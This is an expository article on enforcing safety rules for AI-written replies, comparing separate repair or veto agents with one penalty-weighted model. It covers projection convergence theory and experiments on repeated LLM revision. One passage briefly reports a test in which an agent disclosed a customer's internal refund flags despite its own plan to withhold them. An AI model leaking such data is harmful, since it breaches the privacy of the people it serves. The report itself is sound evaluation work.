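# Dividing safety rules among several AI agents, or weighing them as penalties in one model

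## Rules as sets of acceptable outputs, and two ways to enforce them

An AI system that writes on behalf of a company, a hospital or a public office usually has to obey several rules at once. Its developers can enforce those rules in two broad ways. They can assign each rule to a separate AI agent, which corrects or blocks a draft that all the agents share. Or they can use one model with a single objective that adds points for usefulness and subtracts points for every broken rule. Scofield (2026), in *Multi-Agent Constraint Factorization Reveals Latent Invariant Solution Structure*, argues on mathematical grounds that the choice affects which outputs a system settles on, even when every agent has the same information.

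### A reply to a customer

Take an online shop that sells blood-pressure monitors and uses a language model to draft its e-mails. A customer writes that her new monitor keeps showing high readings. She asks whether she should take more of her medication, and whether she can send the monitor back. The shop's records hold her phone number, her address and a note from an earlier call about her heart condition. Its terms allow returns within 30 days of delivery, for a full refund minus the return postage. The reply has to obey three rules:

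- it reveals no personal data;
- it gives no medical advice;
- it states the refund terms correctly.

A short e-mail obeys all three rules if it states the 30 days and the postage and says the shop cannot answer questions about medication. It would break the privacy rule if it opened with "given your heart condition", the medical rule if it told her to wait a week before changing her dose, and the refund rule if it promised her 45 days, even if she would like that reply best.

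Following one of these rules does little to ensure that an agent follows the others. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a paper on training customer-support agents, describes a referral programme in which the agent can look up the bonus due to the person who sent the invitation. If the agent tells the invited friend that amount, the statement is true but breaks the disclosure rules. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test scenario in which refunds and privacy conflict. The agent's planning notes included a reminder to keep internal flags from the customer, but its reply listed them anyway, including the shop's concerns about her past refund behaviour.

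Researchers can also build such cases on purpose. Broyde and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, modelled an assistant that writes to patients under four rules: no identifying health information, plain language, no diagnosis or prescription, and no endorsing complaints about the clinic. They generated 500 pairs of texts. In each pair, one text obeys all four rules and the other, matched in length, breaks exactly one.

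### Acceptable sets and their overlap

A *rule*, called a constraint in the mathematical literature, is a requirement that an output either satisfies or breaks. The *acceptable set* of a rule contains every output that satisfies it, even if the output has other faults. For example, the acceptable set of the refund rule includes e-mails that are rude, print the customer's phone number, or diagnose her, as long as they state the 30 days and the postage correctly.

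In Scofield's treatment, an output belongs to a rule's set if the agent responsible for that rule finds nothing to correct. The agent's judgements define the set implicitly, and nobody writes it out. For some rules, an ordinary program can do the judging. *CXBench* (2026), a collection of 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, uses fixed program checks for requirements such as the order of steps and permission to use a tool, and a language model for requirements that depend on meaning. A program that searches for phone numbers enforces nearly the rule its author had in mind, but a language model that looks for medical advice enforces its own interpretation of the rule. If it counts "please ask your doctor" as advice, the set of acceptable outputs is smaller than the shop intended.

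The *joint acceptable set* contains the outputs that satisfy every rule, which makes it the intersection of the acceptable sets. For the customer reply, with *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ for the three rules,

*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *A*₃.

Mathematicians call *A* the feasible set. Adding a rule can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. *Optimization Problems*, a textbook appendix, calls a rule redundant if deleting it leaves the feasible set unchanged. A rule against printing the customer's address would be redundant given the general rule against personal data, and an agent assigned to enforce it would reject only outputs that the general rule already excludes.

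Rules can also contradict one another. Suppose the shop added a fourth rule, that every e-mail about a refund must name the bank account which will receive the money. No e-mail could obey that rule and the privacy rule together. The joint acceptable set would be empty, and a set of rules in that condition is *infeasible*. (The textbook applies the word to single points as well; of a single e-mail it is plainer to say that it breaks a rule.)

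Whether this can happen depends partly on how people phrase the rules. A system can always satisfy a list made up only of prohibitions on its own actions by doing nothing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, uses this fact. Its few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, restrict only what Claude itself does, so a refusal satisfies all of them at once. Doing nothing would not satisfy the rules for the customer reply. Two of them are prohibitions, but the refund rule requires a statement, and an empty e-mail does not contain one.

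### Usefulness, penalties and weights

An e-mail can obey every rule and still be of little help. So besides obeying the rules, the system pursues a *task objective*, which is a measure of usefulness. For the shop, this might be customers' reported satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. Without a task objective, every member of the joint acceptable set is equally good.

A *penalty* is a number that is zero when an output satisfies a rule and grows with the size of the violation. For the refund rule, it could be the number of days by which the stated period differs from 30, so a promise of 45 days would have a penalty of 15. The designer multiplies each penalty by a *weight*, adds the results, and balances the total against the task objective.

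The weight can determine which e-mail scores higher, even when the rule and the violation stay the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the correct e-mail earns a satisfaction of 70 and the e-mail with the false promise earns 90. At a weight of 1, the false promise scores 90 − 15 = 75 and beats the correct e-mail. At a weight of 2, it scores 90 − 30 = 60 and loses.

### The two designs in outline

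The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. In a language-model agent, a language model *m* receives an objective *o*, its environment *e* and an input *x*, and returns a text or an action *y*. The survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025) writes this as *y* = *m*(*o*, *e*, *x*). Several such agents can work on one draft if each can read and change it. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) revisits an old arrangement of this kind, in which the participants interact only through what they write on a shared board.

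In the divided design, one agent writes the e-mail and the others take turns revising it. A privacy agent deletes the mention of the heart condition, a medical agent deletes the remark about the dose, and a refund agent changes 45 days to 30. Each is a *repair agent*, which rewrites the shared draft to satisfy its own rule. Then the round starts again, because the refund agent may have pasted in an order record containing a phone number. In Scofield's model, all the agents see the same request and the same draft, and they differ only in which rules they are authorized to apply. The paper's main theorem is about where these rounds lead. A simpler version replaces repair agents with *checkers*, which judge whether the draft satisfies a rule but do not rewrite it. If one negative verdict is enough to stop the e-mail, the checkers have a *veto*.

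The undivided design uses a *penalty-weighted model*, a single model that optimises the sum of its task objective and all the weighted penalties. Developers usually build in the trade-off during training. The common starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a variant called Safe RLHF, which learns helpfulness and harm separately and then raises helpfulness while keeping the average harm under a limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard method, in which training also adjusts the weight on harm in response to violations.

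*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which uses a fixed weight and applies the penalty only when expected harm exceeds the limit, states that it enforces safety in expectation, meaning on average, and not for each sample. A model trained this way could send a customer a paragraph about her heart condition and still stay within its limit, if enough of its other e-mails were clean. The literature also calls this a "constraint", but it applies to the model's overall behavior, so no individual e-mail has to satisfy it.

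### How many judges, and how much a verdict counts

The two designs differ in how many agents judge an output and in whether a broken rule stops the output or only lowers its score. Scofield's main comparison changes both at once. It compares several agents that each enforce a single rule exactly with one agent that trades all the penalties off against each other. If the team did better, the comparison alone could not show whether that was because of the division of labour or the exact enforcement.

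The two choices are easy to make separately in practice. OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a page of documentation for the company's Guardrails software, explains that a violation blocks execution by default, but a developer can keep the same checks, turn off the blocking and just read which checks failed. The model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* takes a written policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning, and the developer decides what to do with it. One model can also judge text against many rules. For one of the tests in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company gave that same model several policies at once.

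So there are four combinations, and real systems exist for each.

*One judge that blocks.* Anthropic wants Claude's hard constraints to work as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions", without being weighed against other considerations. The same model writes and filters. This is Anthropic's intention, and training may achieve it only imperfectly. Broyde and Joshi put the filter outside the writing model. In the fuller version of their design, a small classifier estimates a single probability, for all four rules together, that a text violates the policy. It passes texts below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends those in between to a larger model.

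*One judge that scores.* This is the penalty-weighted model, with *Certifiable Safe RLHF* as an instance.

*Several judges that block.* Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service well suited to checking the customer reply. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists separate filters for sensitive personal information, for topics the operator has banned, and for claims not supported by a source text, such as the shop's refund terms. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service replaces a reply that fails with a prepared message or masks the sensitive part. Masking is a small repair, so the line between checkers and repair agents is not sharp.

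*Several judges that score.* In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) have a model produce candidate answers, which several verifiers approve or reject. Each verifier checks an assigned aspect, such as logical soundness, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. They applied this to mathematics, science and programming questions, not to safety rules, but votes can be counted the same way for safety rules. With one verifier per rule, an e-mail that all three approve beats any e-mail with two approvals. If no e-mail gets three approvals, the system sends one that at least one verifier rejected.

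| | A broken rule blocks the output | A broken rule lowers the output's score |
|---|---|---|
| **One judge** | One model with a hard filter: Claude's hard constraints (Anthropic), or a single classifier for all rules (Broyde and Joshi) | One penalty-weighted model: *Certifiable Safe RLHF* |
| **Several judges** | Several checkers with a veto: Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Several scorers whose marks the system adds: Multi-Agent Verification (Lifshitz and colleagues) |

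A team of repair agents belongs in the bottom row, but its column depends on when the editing stops. If the system releases an e-mail only after a full round in which no agent changed anything, any one agent can hold the e-mail back, so each effectively has a veto. If the system always stops after three rounds, it sends the last draft with any violations that remain.

Some systems use both methods. Anthropic reserves the hard filter for a short list of extreme cases and leaves most of Claude's decisions to a weighing of costs and benefits. It can also be unclear whether a system has one judge or several. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes a scoring method in which one language model answers yes or no to each criterion independently, and the score is a weighted sum of the answers, usually with equal weights. With equal weights, an e-mail that printed the phone number but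 was otherwise faultless would score two thirds. This method resembles a panel because each criterion is judged separately, but it also resembles a single judge because any blind spot in the model affects every answer.

### What the designs have to answer for

For any cell of the table, we can ask whether the e-mail the shop finally sends is in the joint acceptable set. Repair agents might never produce such an e-mail, however many rounds of editing they do. A penalty-weighted model might give its best score to an e-mail outside the set, and checkers might judge an e-mail wrongly.

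Rules can also conflict. For example, the privacy agent may delete an account number that the refund agent then puts back. If no e-mail can satisfy every rule, checkers with a veto would return nothing, while a penalty-weighted model still returns an e-mail, and its weights determine which rule it breaks.

Separate checks also add expense and delay. AWS charges for each type of policy that a customer configures, and Broyde and Joshi built their small classifier because calling a remote judge at every turn slows a conversation. Anthropic also considers overcautious refusals a serious problem. For example, a customer who gets a blocked-message notice still does not know whether she can return the monitor.

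## Agents that correct one draft in turn

When repair agents take turns editing one draft, each can undo another's fixes. Scofield's main theorem gives conditions under which repeated rounds of editing still approach the joint acceptable set. The theorem is geometric, so the draft must first be represented as a point.

### Drafts as points, repairs as projections

Suppose two numbers, the return period it promises and the postage it quotes, completely described the shop's e-mail. Every possible e-mail would then be a point in a plane, and similar e-mails would lie close together. Scofield assumes a far richer description of this kind, in which a function *E* assigns each state of the agents' dialogue a point *x* in a Hilbert space. Such a space can have infinitely many dimensions, but distances and angles behave as they do in a plane. The agents never see *x*, but it moves as they read and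 edit text.

The acceptable set *A*ᵢ of each rule is now a region of this space. Scofield assumes that the region is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as a disc does but a ring doesn't. The joint acceptable set *A* must contain at least one point.

In the idealised model, each agent applies a *projection*, the smallest change that moves a point into a given set:

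*P*ᵢ(*x*) = the point *z* in *A*ᵢ for which the distance ‖*z* − *x*‖ is smallest.

Such an agent is a perfectly restrained copy editor. It leaves an acceptable draft alone, and it changes an unacceptable one just enough to satisfy its own rule. In one round, each of the *m* agents acts once, on the draft that the previous agent left behind:

*T*(*x*) = *P*ₘ(… *P*₂(*P*₁(*x*)) …).

### The theorem and why it holds

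Theorem 5.1 in Scofield's paper concerns what happens when the agents repeat this round forever. It has two parts. First, from any starting draft, a round never takes the draft further from any point of the joint acceptable set:

‖*T*(*x*) − *a*‖ ≤ ‖*x* − *a*‖ for every *a* in *A*.

Mathematicians call this property Fejér monotonicity. Second, every limit point of the sequence lies in *A*, a limit point being one that the drafts keep coming back arbitrarily close to. (In infinitely many dimensions the theorem uses a weaker notion of closeness. For points that a computer can store as a finite list of numbers, the two notions coincide.)

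The proof starts from a single repair. Take a draft *x*, an agent with set *A*ᵢ, and any jointly acceptable point *a*. Seen from the repaired draft *P*ᵢ(*x*), the directions back to *x* and on to *a* form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from *P*ᵢ(*x*) towards *a* would come nearer to *x*, and by convexity that step would stay inside *A*ᵢ, so *P*ᵢ(*x*) could not have been the nearest point. Pythagoras then gives

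‖*P*ᵢ(*x*) − *a*‖² ≤ ‖*x* − *a*‖² − ‖*x* − *P*ᵢ(*x*)‖².

So a repair of length *s* cuts the squared distance to every jointly acceptable point by at least *s*². This proves the first part.

Because a squared distance cannot fall below zero, the squares of all the repairs add up to no more than the initial squared distance, so the repairs must shrink towards zero. Let *p* be a limit point of the sequence of drafts. Right after agent *i* acts, the draft lies in *A*ᵢ. Since the edits within a round become vanishingly small, these drafts also keep returning close to *p*, and because *A*ᵢ is closed, *p* belongs to *A*ᵢ. This holds for every agent, so *p* lies in the joint acceptable set. No repair increases the draft's distance from any point of that set, so once the draft is close to *p* it stays close, and it converges to *p*.

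Scofield's short printed proof skips the middle of this argument. Scofield infers that the limit points lie in *A* because the draft never moves farther from *A*. This doesn't follow, because a draft outside *A* that nobody edits never moves farther from it either. Bauschke and Combettes (2001), in *A Weak-to-Strong Convergence Principle for Fejér-Monotone Methods in Hilbert Spaces*, give an example in which the point keeps jumping between *x* and −*x*, always at the same distance from its target at zero. They also prove the missing step, that the squared edits have a finite sum, so the theorem is correct, but its support comes from the older literature.

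Ginat (2018), in *The Method of Alternating Projections*, an Oxford dissertation, dates the first major result in that literature to a 1949 paper by John von Neumann, which Scofield's reference list dates to 1933. Von Neumann treated two sets, each a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. Halperin extended the result in 1962 to any number of such sets in a fixed order, and Bregman in 1965 to closed convex sets, which is the case Scofield needs. Bauschke and Borwein's 1996 survey, which Scofield cites, then used the never-moving-away property to unify many results of this type. Engineers also use such methods, and Borwein (2015), in *Convex Feasibility Problems*, lists medical imaging among the applications. Scofield adds the proposal that language models with different roles behave roughly like projections.

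The older results also allow the agents' schedule to vary. In the version that Bauschke and Combettes analyse, the agents can act in any order as long as each gets a turn within some fixed number of steps.

The order can still change where the draft ends up. Let rule 1 require *x*₂ ≤ 0 and rule 2 require *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 0, and start from the point (2, 1). If agent 1 goes first, it moves the draft to (2, 0), and agent 2 then moves it to (1, −1). If agent 2 goes first, it moves the draft to (½, −½), and agent 1 has nothing to correct. Both results satisfy both rules, but only the second is the acceptable point nearest to the original draft. Ginat notes that the loop finds the nearest jointly acceptable point when the sets are lines and planes, but may find a different one with other convex sets. Scofield is right that the order does not affect which drafts count as solutions, but it may affect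 which of them the customer receives.

### How many rounds it takes

Knowing that the draft converges to a limit is of little use to a shop that has to send its e-mail today. The simplest case where convergence takes time has two rules, each a line in the plane. Rule 1 requires *x*₂ = 0 and rule 2 requires *x*₂ = *x*₁. The lines cross at (0, 0), so the joint acceptable set is that single point.

The draft starts at (1, 0), which satisfies rule 1 and breaks rule 2. Agent 2 moves it to the nearest point on rule 2's line, (½, ½). That breaks rule 1, so agent 1 moves the draft down to (½, 0). This first round halves the distance to the solution, (0, 0). The next round ends at (¼, 0), and after ten rounds the draft is at (1/1024, 0), but it never reaches the solution. After each round, the draft satisfies rule 1 exactly, because agent 1 acted last, but it still breaks rule 2 slightly.

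The half-planes in the earlier example were an easier case because their overlap was wide and the loop ended inside it. The theorem does not guarantee that the loop will end in the overlap. If the shop stops after three rounds and the refund agent always goes last, the refund terms will be right, but the draft may still break the privacy or medical rules.

The speed depends on the angle *θ* between the lines. Each projection multiplies the distance to the crossing point by cos *θ*, so a round of two projections multiplies it by cos² *θ*. *Optimal rates of convergence of matrices with applications* (2014) gives the same factor for planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents, provided the angle is suitably defined.

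| Angle between the two lines | Error left after one round | Rounds for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0% | 1 |
| 60° | 25% | 4 |
| 45° | 50% | 7 |
| 10° | 97% | about 150 |

With two agents, 150 rounds take 300 language model calls for one e-mail. The loop is slow here because the lines cross at only 10 degrees and stay close together for a long way. Even a draft far from the crossing point breaks either rule only slightly, so each agent makes only a small repair.

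Ginat describes a 60-degree case that needs only a piece of string and two paperclips, which divide the string into three parts. Folding the right end over to the left clip and sliding the right clip into the fold makes the middle and right parts equal. Doing the same from the other side makes the left and middle parts equal, but makes the first pair slightly unequal again. Repeating the two folds brings the clips closer to the one-third and two-thirds marks, and the error falls fourfold per round. On a one-metre string, the left clip is within 1.1 centimetres of its mark after three rounds.

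Badea, Grivaux and Müller (2010), in *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections*, extend the notion of angle to more than two sets, and thus to larger teams. *Optimal rates of convergence of matrices with applications* shows that lengthening the move made in each round can speed up convergence. At 10 degrees, the best move is nearly double the usual length and reduces the 150 rounds to about 76. It is hard to see how to apply this to a privacy agent that has already deleted a phone number, since it has nothing more to delete.

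### Where text departs from the assumptions

All of this holds for points and projections, but whether it holds for e-mails depends on *E*, the function that turns text into points. Scofield does not specify *E*, so the model's assumptions about distance and shape cannot be tested directly. Ordinary examples give reason to doubt several of them.

Convexity requires that anything halfway between two acceptable drafts is acceptable too. Suppose the shop offered 30 days for a refund in money or 60 days for store credit. An e-mail that mentioned either offer would be correct, but one halfway between them, promising 45 days, would be wrong. Rules that can be satisfied in several separate ways generally fail this requirement, and they are common in writing.

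The agents can fail to reach an acceptable draft even when one exists. Suppose rule 1 requires *x*₂ = 0, as before, and only (0, 1) and (5, 0) satisfy rule 2. Then only (5, 0) satisfies both rules. From (0, 0), agent 2 moves the draft to (0, 1), the nearer of its two points, and agent 1 moves it back. The agents repeat these two edits forever. The proof fails at its first step because agent 2's repair increased the draft's distance from the solution from 5 to about 5.1. The outcome now also depends on the starting point. From any point on the rule 1 line with *x*₁ between 2.4 and 5, agent 2 would move the draft to (5, 0) and the loop would end.

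The same thing can happen to the shop. Say a refund e-mail has to tell the customer where her money will go, either by quoting her account number or by sending her to a page where she can log in to see it. Quoting the number only requires inserting a phrase, while referring her to the page requires rewriting the paragraph. A refund agent that makes the smallest change inserts the number, the privacy agent deletes it, and the refund agent inserts it again. The agents repeat this cycle because they make only the smallest change, which is the same property that makes projections work in the theorem. A human editor would probably notice the pattern after the second round and rewrite the paragraph. A capable language model might too, but then it would no longer be applying a projection.

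The assumption that the joint acceptable set is non-empty is easier to defend for the three rules of the original reply, because at least one short e-mail satisfies all three. If no e-mail did, the agents could have kept revising the draft in an endless cycle. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (2018) reviews the theory of such cases.

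Scofield's model also allows repairs more general than exact projections, provided they leave acceptable drafts alone, reduce the violation in other drafts, and are *non-expansive*, meaning that two drafts are never further apart after the repair than before it. Projections onto convex sets are always non-expansive, but edits by a language model often are not. For example, suppose two drafts are identical except that one says "your heart condition" and the other says "your new monitor". If the privacy agent rewrites the first and leaves the second alone, the two texts end up less alike than they were. A language model that picks its words partly by chance can also turn the same draft into two different texts on two runs, so a distance of zero becomes positive.

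Bauschke and Combettes show that the draft still converges if each repair covers only part of the way to the acceptable set, provided that the part never drops below some fixed share. In the two-line example, agents that go half the way would take the draft from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.125) in one round. This is slower than making full repairs, and the draft ends the round breaking both rules instead of one. Scofield proves a similar result for agents that balance the size of their own rule's penalty against the size of the edit. If their steps shrink at a suitable rate, the draft approaches a point where the sum of the penalties is smallest. When the rules are compatible, the points with the smallest sum are exactly the joint acceptable set. Neither result covers an agent that sometimes edits in the wrong direction.

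Scofield concedes that noisy or inconsistent repairs weaken the guarantees, and that the theory describes which solutions the agents can reach in principle, not how a deployed system performs. The paper reports no experiment. Theorem 5.1 does not establish that a single model generally cannot reach the same solutions; that claim rests on a separate argument. Scofield's contact address is at Sentienta, a company the paper does not describe.

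### What happens when language models revise repeatedly

The closest experimental evidence on such loops comes from *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 19 language models wrote a text under several rules and then revised it up to eight times. After each draft, an ordinary program listed every remaining violation, and the loop stopped at the first draft that satisfied all the rules.

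The rules came in three families, with 480 cases each:

- *exact length*: hit an exact word count and keep three to five specified words or phrases;
- *lexical*: use given words, in some cases at given positions or at the ends of given sentences;
- *compositional*: write a given number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within length limits.

Jiang and colleagues built the cases from human-written texts that satisfy the rules, so every case had at least one acceptable answer. The feedback was also complete and correct by design. This is easier than enforcing safety rules in practice, since no program can list every way an e-mail might amount to medical advice.

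The study tests two assumptions that Scofield's model makes about any agent, whether or not the rules are divided: that a reviser reduces a violation when it knows exactly what is wrong, and that a draft that has stopped changing is acceptable. The study does not measure what separate repair agents would achieve, because one model handled all the rules at once.

The table shows the share of cases that satisfied every rule, first in the initial draft and then within eight revisions.

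| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% → 43.0% | 47.3% → 65.4% | 91.9% → 98.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% → 15.6% | 28.3% → 43.3% | 40.6% → 70.6% |

The loop almost always succeeded for the two strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol met the exact-length rules in 5% of cases at the first attempt, 63% after two revisions and 96% after four. Across all 19 models, the average final success rate was 42.2% for exact length, 47.3% for lexical rules and 77.1% for compositional ones. Better first drafts did not explain the differences between models. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same 240 exact-length drafts, all written by Llama, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases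 and Qwen in 17.1%.

A separate experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows why some models do so badly. They gave models fixed texts and asked them to add or remove between 1 and 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90.1% of the time, but 21.1% of its edits overshot or erred so badly that the text ended further from the target than before. Those edits contradict the assumption that a repair reduces the violation. Qwen3 8B left the word count unchanged in 49.8% of its edits, like a repair agent that returns an unacceptable draft as if it had nothing to correct.

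Over several rounds, this second kind of failure dominated. Of the 12,170 runs that never satisfied all the rules, 83% repeated an earlier draft word for word. In 56% the last three drafts were identical, and another 11% ended in a cycle of two to four drafts, much like the account number that goes in and out of the shop's e-mail. Corrections that a model later undid seem to have been rarer, at least for word counts. Among the 650 failed exact-length runs of the seven models that the researchers used through an online interface, 90.2% ended as close to the target length as they had ever been, and only five runs hit the exact count and then lost it. (The design could not reveal whether a model would spoil a fully acceptable draft, because the loop stopped as soon as there was one.)

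More rounds helped little once a run had failed. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 of the failures up to the 32nd revision. Of these, 12 succeeded, 113 did not, and 19 reached the model's input limit. Ten of the 12 successes belonged to Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tried removing the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation when a model had started to repeat itself, leaving only the task, the current draft and its list of violations. In 83 such cases, this made Llama 42.2 percentage points more likely to produce a new draft, but its final success rate rose only from 10.8% to 21.7%. Scofield's theorem assumes that an agent's repair depends only on the current draft, but Llama responded differently to the same draft when the earlier drafts and feedback were removed.

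Two of the earlier studies that Jiang and colleagues review suggest the same thing. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models can keep giving wrong answers even after targeted critiques that draw on the correct answer. Wu and colleagues (2026) followed research abstracts that a model polished repeatedly until the wording stopped changing.

When language models do the editing, a draft that has stopped changing may still break a rule. Scofield identifies the solutions of a multi-agent dialogue with the states that further turns no longer change much. This holds for exact projections, because a draft that every agent leaves alone must satisfy every rule. But more than half of the failed language-model runs ended on a draft that had stopped changing while the program was still listing its violations. If the shop sends its e-mail as soon as a full round passes without edits, it may send one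 that an agent tried to fix and could not. For each agent to have the veto that this stopping rule appears to give it, the agent or a separate checker must also confirm that the draft satisfies that agent's rule.

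## One model that weighs penalties against its task

A penalty-weighted model produces its output without passing drafts between agents. Whether its best-scoring output satisfies the rules depends on the shape of the penalties and the size of their weights. A problem with one unknown shows how.

### One rule and one unknown

Let *f*(*x*) be the *task loss*, a number that falls as the output *x* becomes more useful. Let *p*ᵢ(*x*) be the penalty for rule *i*, and *w*ᵢ its weight. With *m* rules, the model minimises

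*f*(*x*) + *w*₁*p*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₘ*p*ₘ(*x*).

Suppose the shop's e-mails can offer a goodwill credit of 10*x* dollars. Customers like a $30 credit best, so the task loss is *f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − 3)². The shop caps the credit at $10, so an acceptable e-mail has *x* ≤ 1, and the best acceptable offer is $10.

One common penalty is quadratic, (*w*/2)·max(0, *x* − 1)². The "max" makes it zero for any offer within the cap. Above the cap, the total is lowest where its slope is zero:

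(*x* − 3) + *w*(*x* − 1) = 0, so *x* = (3 + *w*)/(1 + *w*).

At a weight of 9, the model offers 1.2, or $12. Larger weights bring the offer closer to $10, but no finite weight makes it exactly $10.

With a linear penalty, *w*·max(0, *x* − 1), the slope of the total above the cap is instead (*x* − 3) + *w*. If *w* is below 2, the slope is zero at *x* = 3 − *w*, which is still above the cap. If *w* is 2 or more, the slope is positive everywhere above the cap, so lowering the offer improves the score until the offer reaches $10.

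| Weight | Offer with the quadratic penalty | Offer with the linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 | $30 |
| 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $16.67 | $10 |
| 9 | $12 | $10 |
| 99 | $10.20 | $10 |

The difference comes from the slopes at the cap, where raising the offer reduces the task loss at a rate of 2. The quadratic penalty is flat there, so a small enough violation always reduces the task loss by more than it increases the penalty. The linear penalty rises at its full rate from the first cent over the cap. Mathematicians call a penalty *exact* if some finite weight makes the best-scoring point the same as the best acceptable one.

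### The price of a rule

The threshold of 2 is the rule's *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the lowest achievable task loss would fall if the shop relaxed the rule. With a cap of *b*, that loss is ½(*b* − 3)², and its slope at *b* = 1 is −2. If the cap were $40, the multiplier would be zero, because the model would offer $30 anyway. As Dhillon, Shi and colleagues explain in *L3Ms* (2024), a rule's multiplier can be above zero only if the solution is exactly at the rule's limit.

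The multiplier gets its name from the *Lagrangian*, a sum that leaves out the "max":

½(*x* − 3)² + *λ*(*x* − 1).

Its lowest point is *x* = 3 − *λ*, so only *λ* = 2 gives the right offer. At *λ* = 3, the model offers nothing, because every dollar below the cap earns a bonus. With the linear penalty, which is clipped at zero, any weight of 2 or more works.

Finding the threshold took one line of algebra because the task loss was known. For a language model, usefulness is a learned score averaged over countless possible requests, and the threshold depends on the slope of that score at the best model that obeys the rules, which the developer has not found yet. The threshold also varies between requests, so a single weight has to exceed the highest threshold of any request the model will receive. For example, if another customer would like $50 best, the threshold for her e-mail is 4, and a model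 with a weight of 3 offers her $20.

Theory gives upper limits on the multiplier. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses one that requires a cautious model, meaning one that obeys the rule with room to spare. Such a model is easy to get, since it can refuse anything doubtful. The multiplier is at most the usefulness this model gives up relative to the best compliant model, divided by its safety margin. In the example, offering no credit leaves a margin of 1 and raises the task loss from 2 to 4.5, so the multiplier is at most 2.5. That is close to the true value of 2, but calculating it requires knowing how useful the best compliant model is. A developer who does not know this can use a task loss of zero, the best conceivable, and get a looser limit of 4.5.

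### Compromises that no weights select

With several rules, the model must also weigh the penalties against each other. Suppose rule 1 requires an e-mail to explain the return terms in full, rule 2 sets a word limit, and the model is choosing among three equally useful drafts. Draft A explains everything but is far too long, draft B is short but leaves the terms out, and draft C is somewhat too long and leaves out some of the terms.

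| Draft | Violation of rule 1 | Violation of rule 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | *w*₂ |
| B | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6(*w*₁ + *w*₂) |

No choice of positive weights selects draft C. The smaller of two weights is at most half their sum, so either A or B scores at most 0.5(*w*₁ + *w*₂), which is lower than C's score. On a plot of the two penalties, C lies beyond the line joining A and B, whose midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). A weighted sum can pick a third draft over both A and B only if it lies on the side of that line nearer zero. A draft at (0.4, 0.4), for example, wins whenever the two weights are fairly similar. Without such a draft, changing the weights switches the choice directly from A to B.

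Yet a shop might reasonably prefer C, whose worst violation is 0.6, while A and B each break one rule completely. At least two changes would make C win. The shop could square the violations before weighting them. With equal weights of 1, A and B then each score 1 and C scores 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. So the quadratic penalty is better at finding balanced compromises, although it never quite enforced the cap on the credit. Alternatively, the shop could tolerate violations of up to 0.6 on each rule and penalise only the excess. C would then have no penalty and win at any positive weights.

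*Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for when a weight can reproduce a limit. The paper is about compressing language models, but the test applies to any finite list of options. Suppose the shop wants the fullest explanation among drafts whose length violation is at most 0.6, which is draft C. For C to win a weighted sum, the weight on length must be at least 1.5 or A beats it, and at most ⅔ or B beats it. No weight meets both conditions, so a weighted sum can't select C.

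The same problem arises between a rule and the task itself. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed weights in deep learning and give the example of minimising cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, subject to sin *x* ≤ *ε*. The solution is the point where sin *x* equals *ε*. If a developer instead minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, every *c* below 1 gives *x* = π/2, which violates the rule, and every *c* above 1 gives *x* = 0, which is stricter than necessary. Even the correct Lagrange multiplier fails, because the sum is concave and so its lowest points are always at the ends of the range.

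Ramirez and colleagues criticize sums like this one, which has no "max" in it, but not penalties that apply only to violations. With *ε* = 0.5 and the clipped penalty *c*·max(0, sin *x* − 0.5), any weight above about 1.73 gives exactly the right answer. That is three times the Lagrange multiplier at the solution, which is about 0.58. So a clipped linear penalty can find an output that satisfies every rule even when the problem has an awkward shape, but the multiplier then doesn't show how large the weight must be. As with draft C, the penalty may still miss a balanced choice among outputs that all break some rule.

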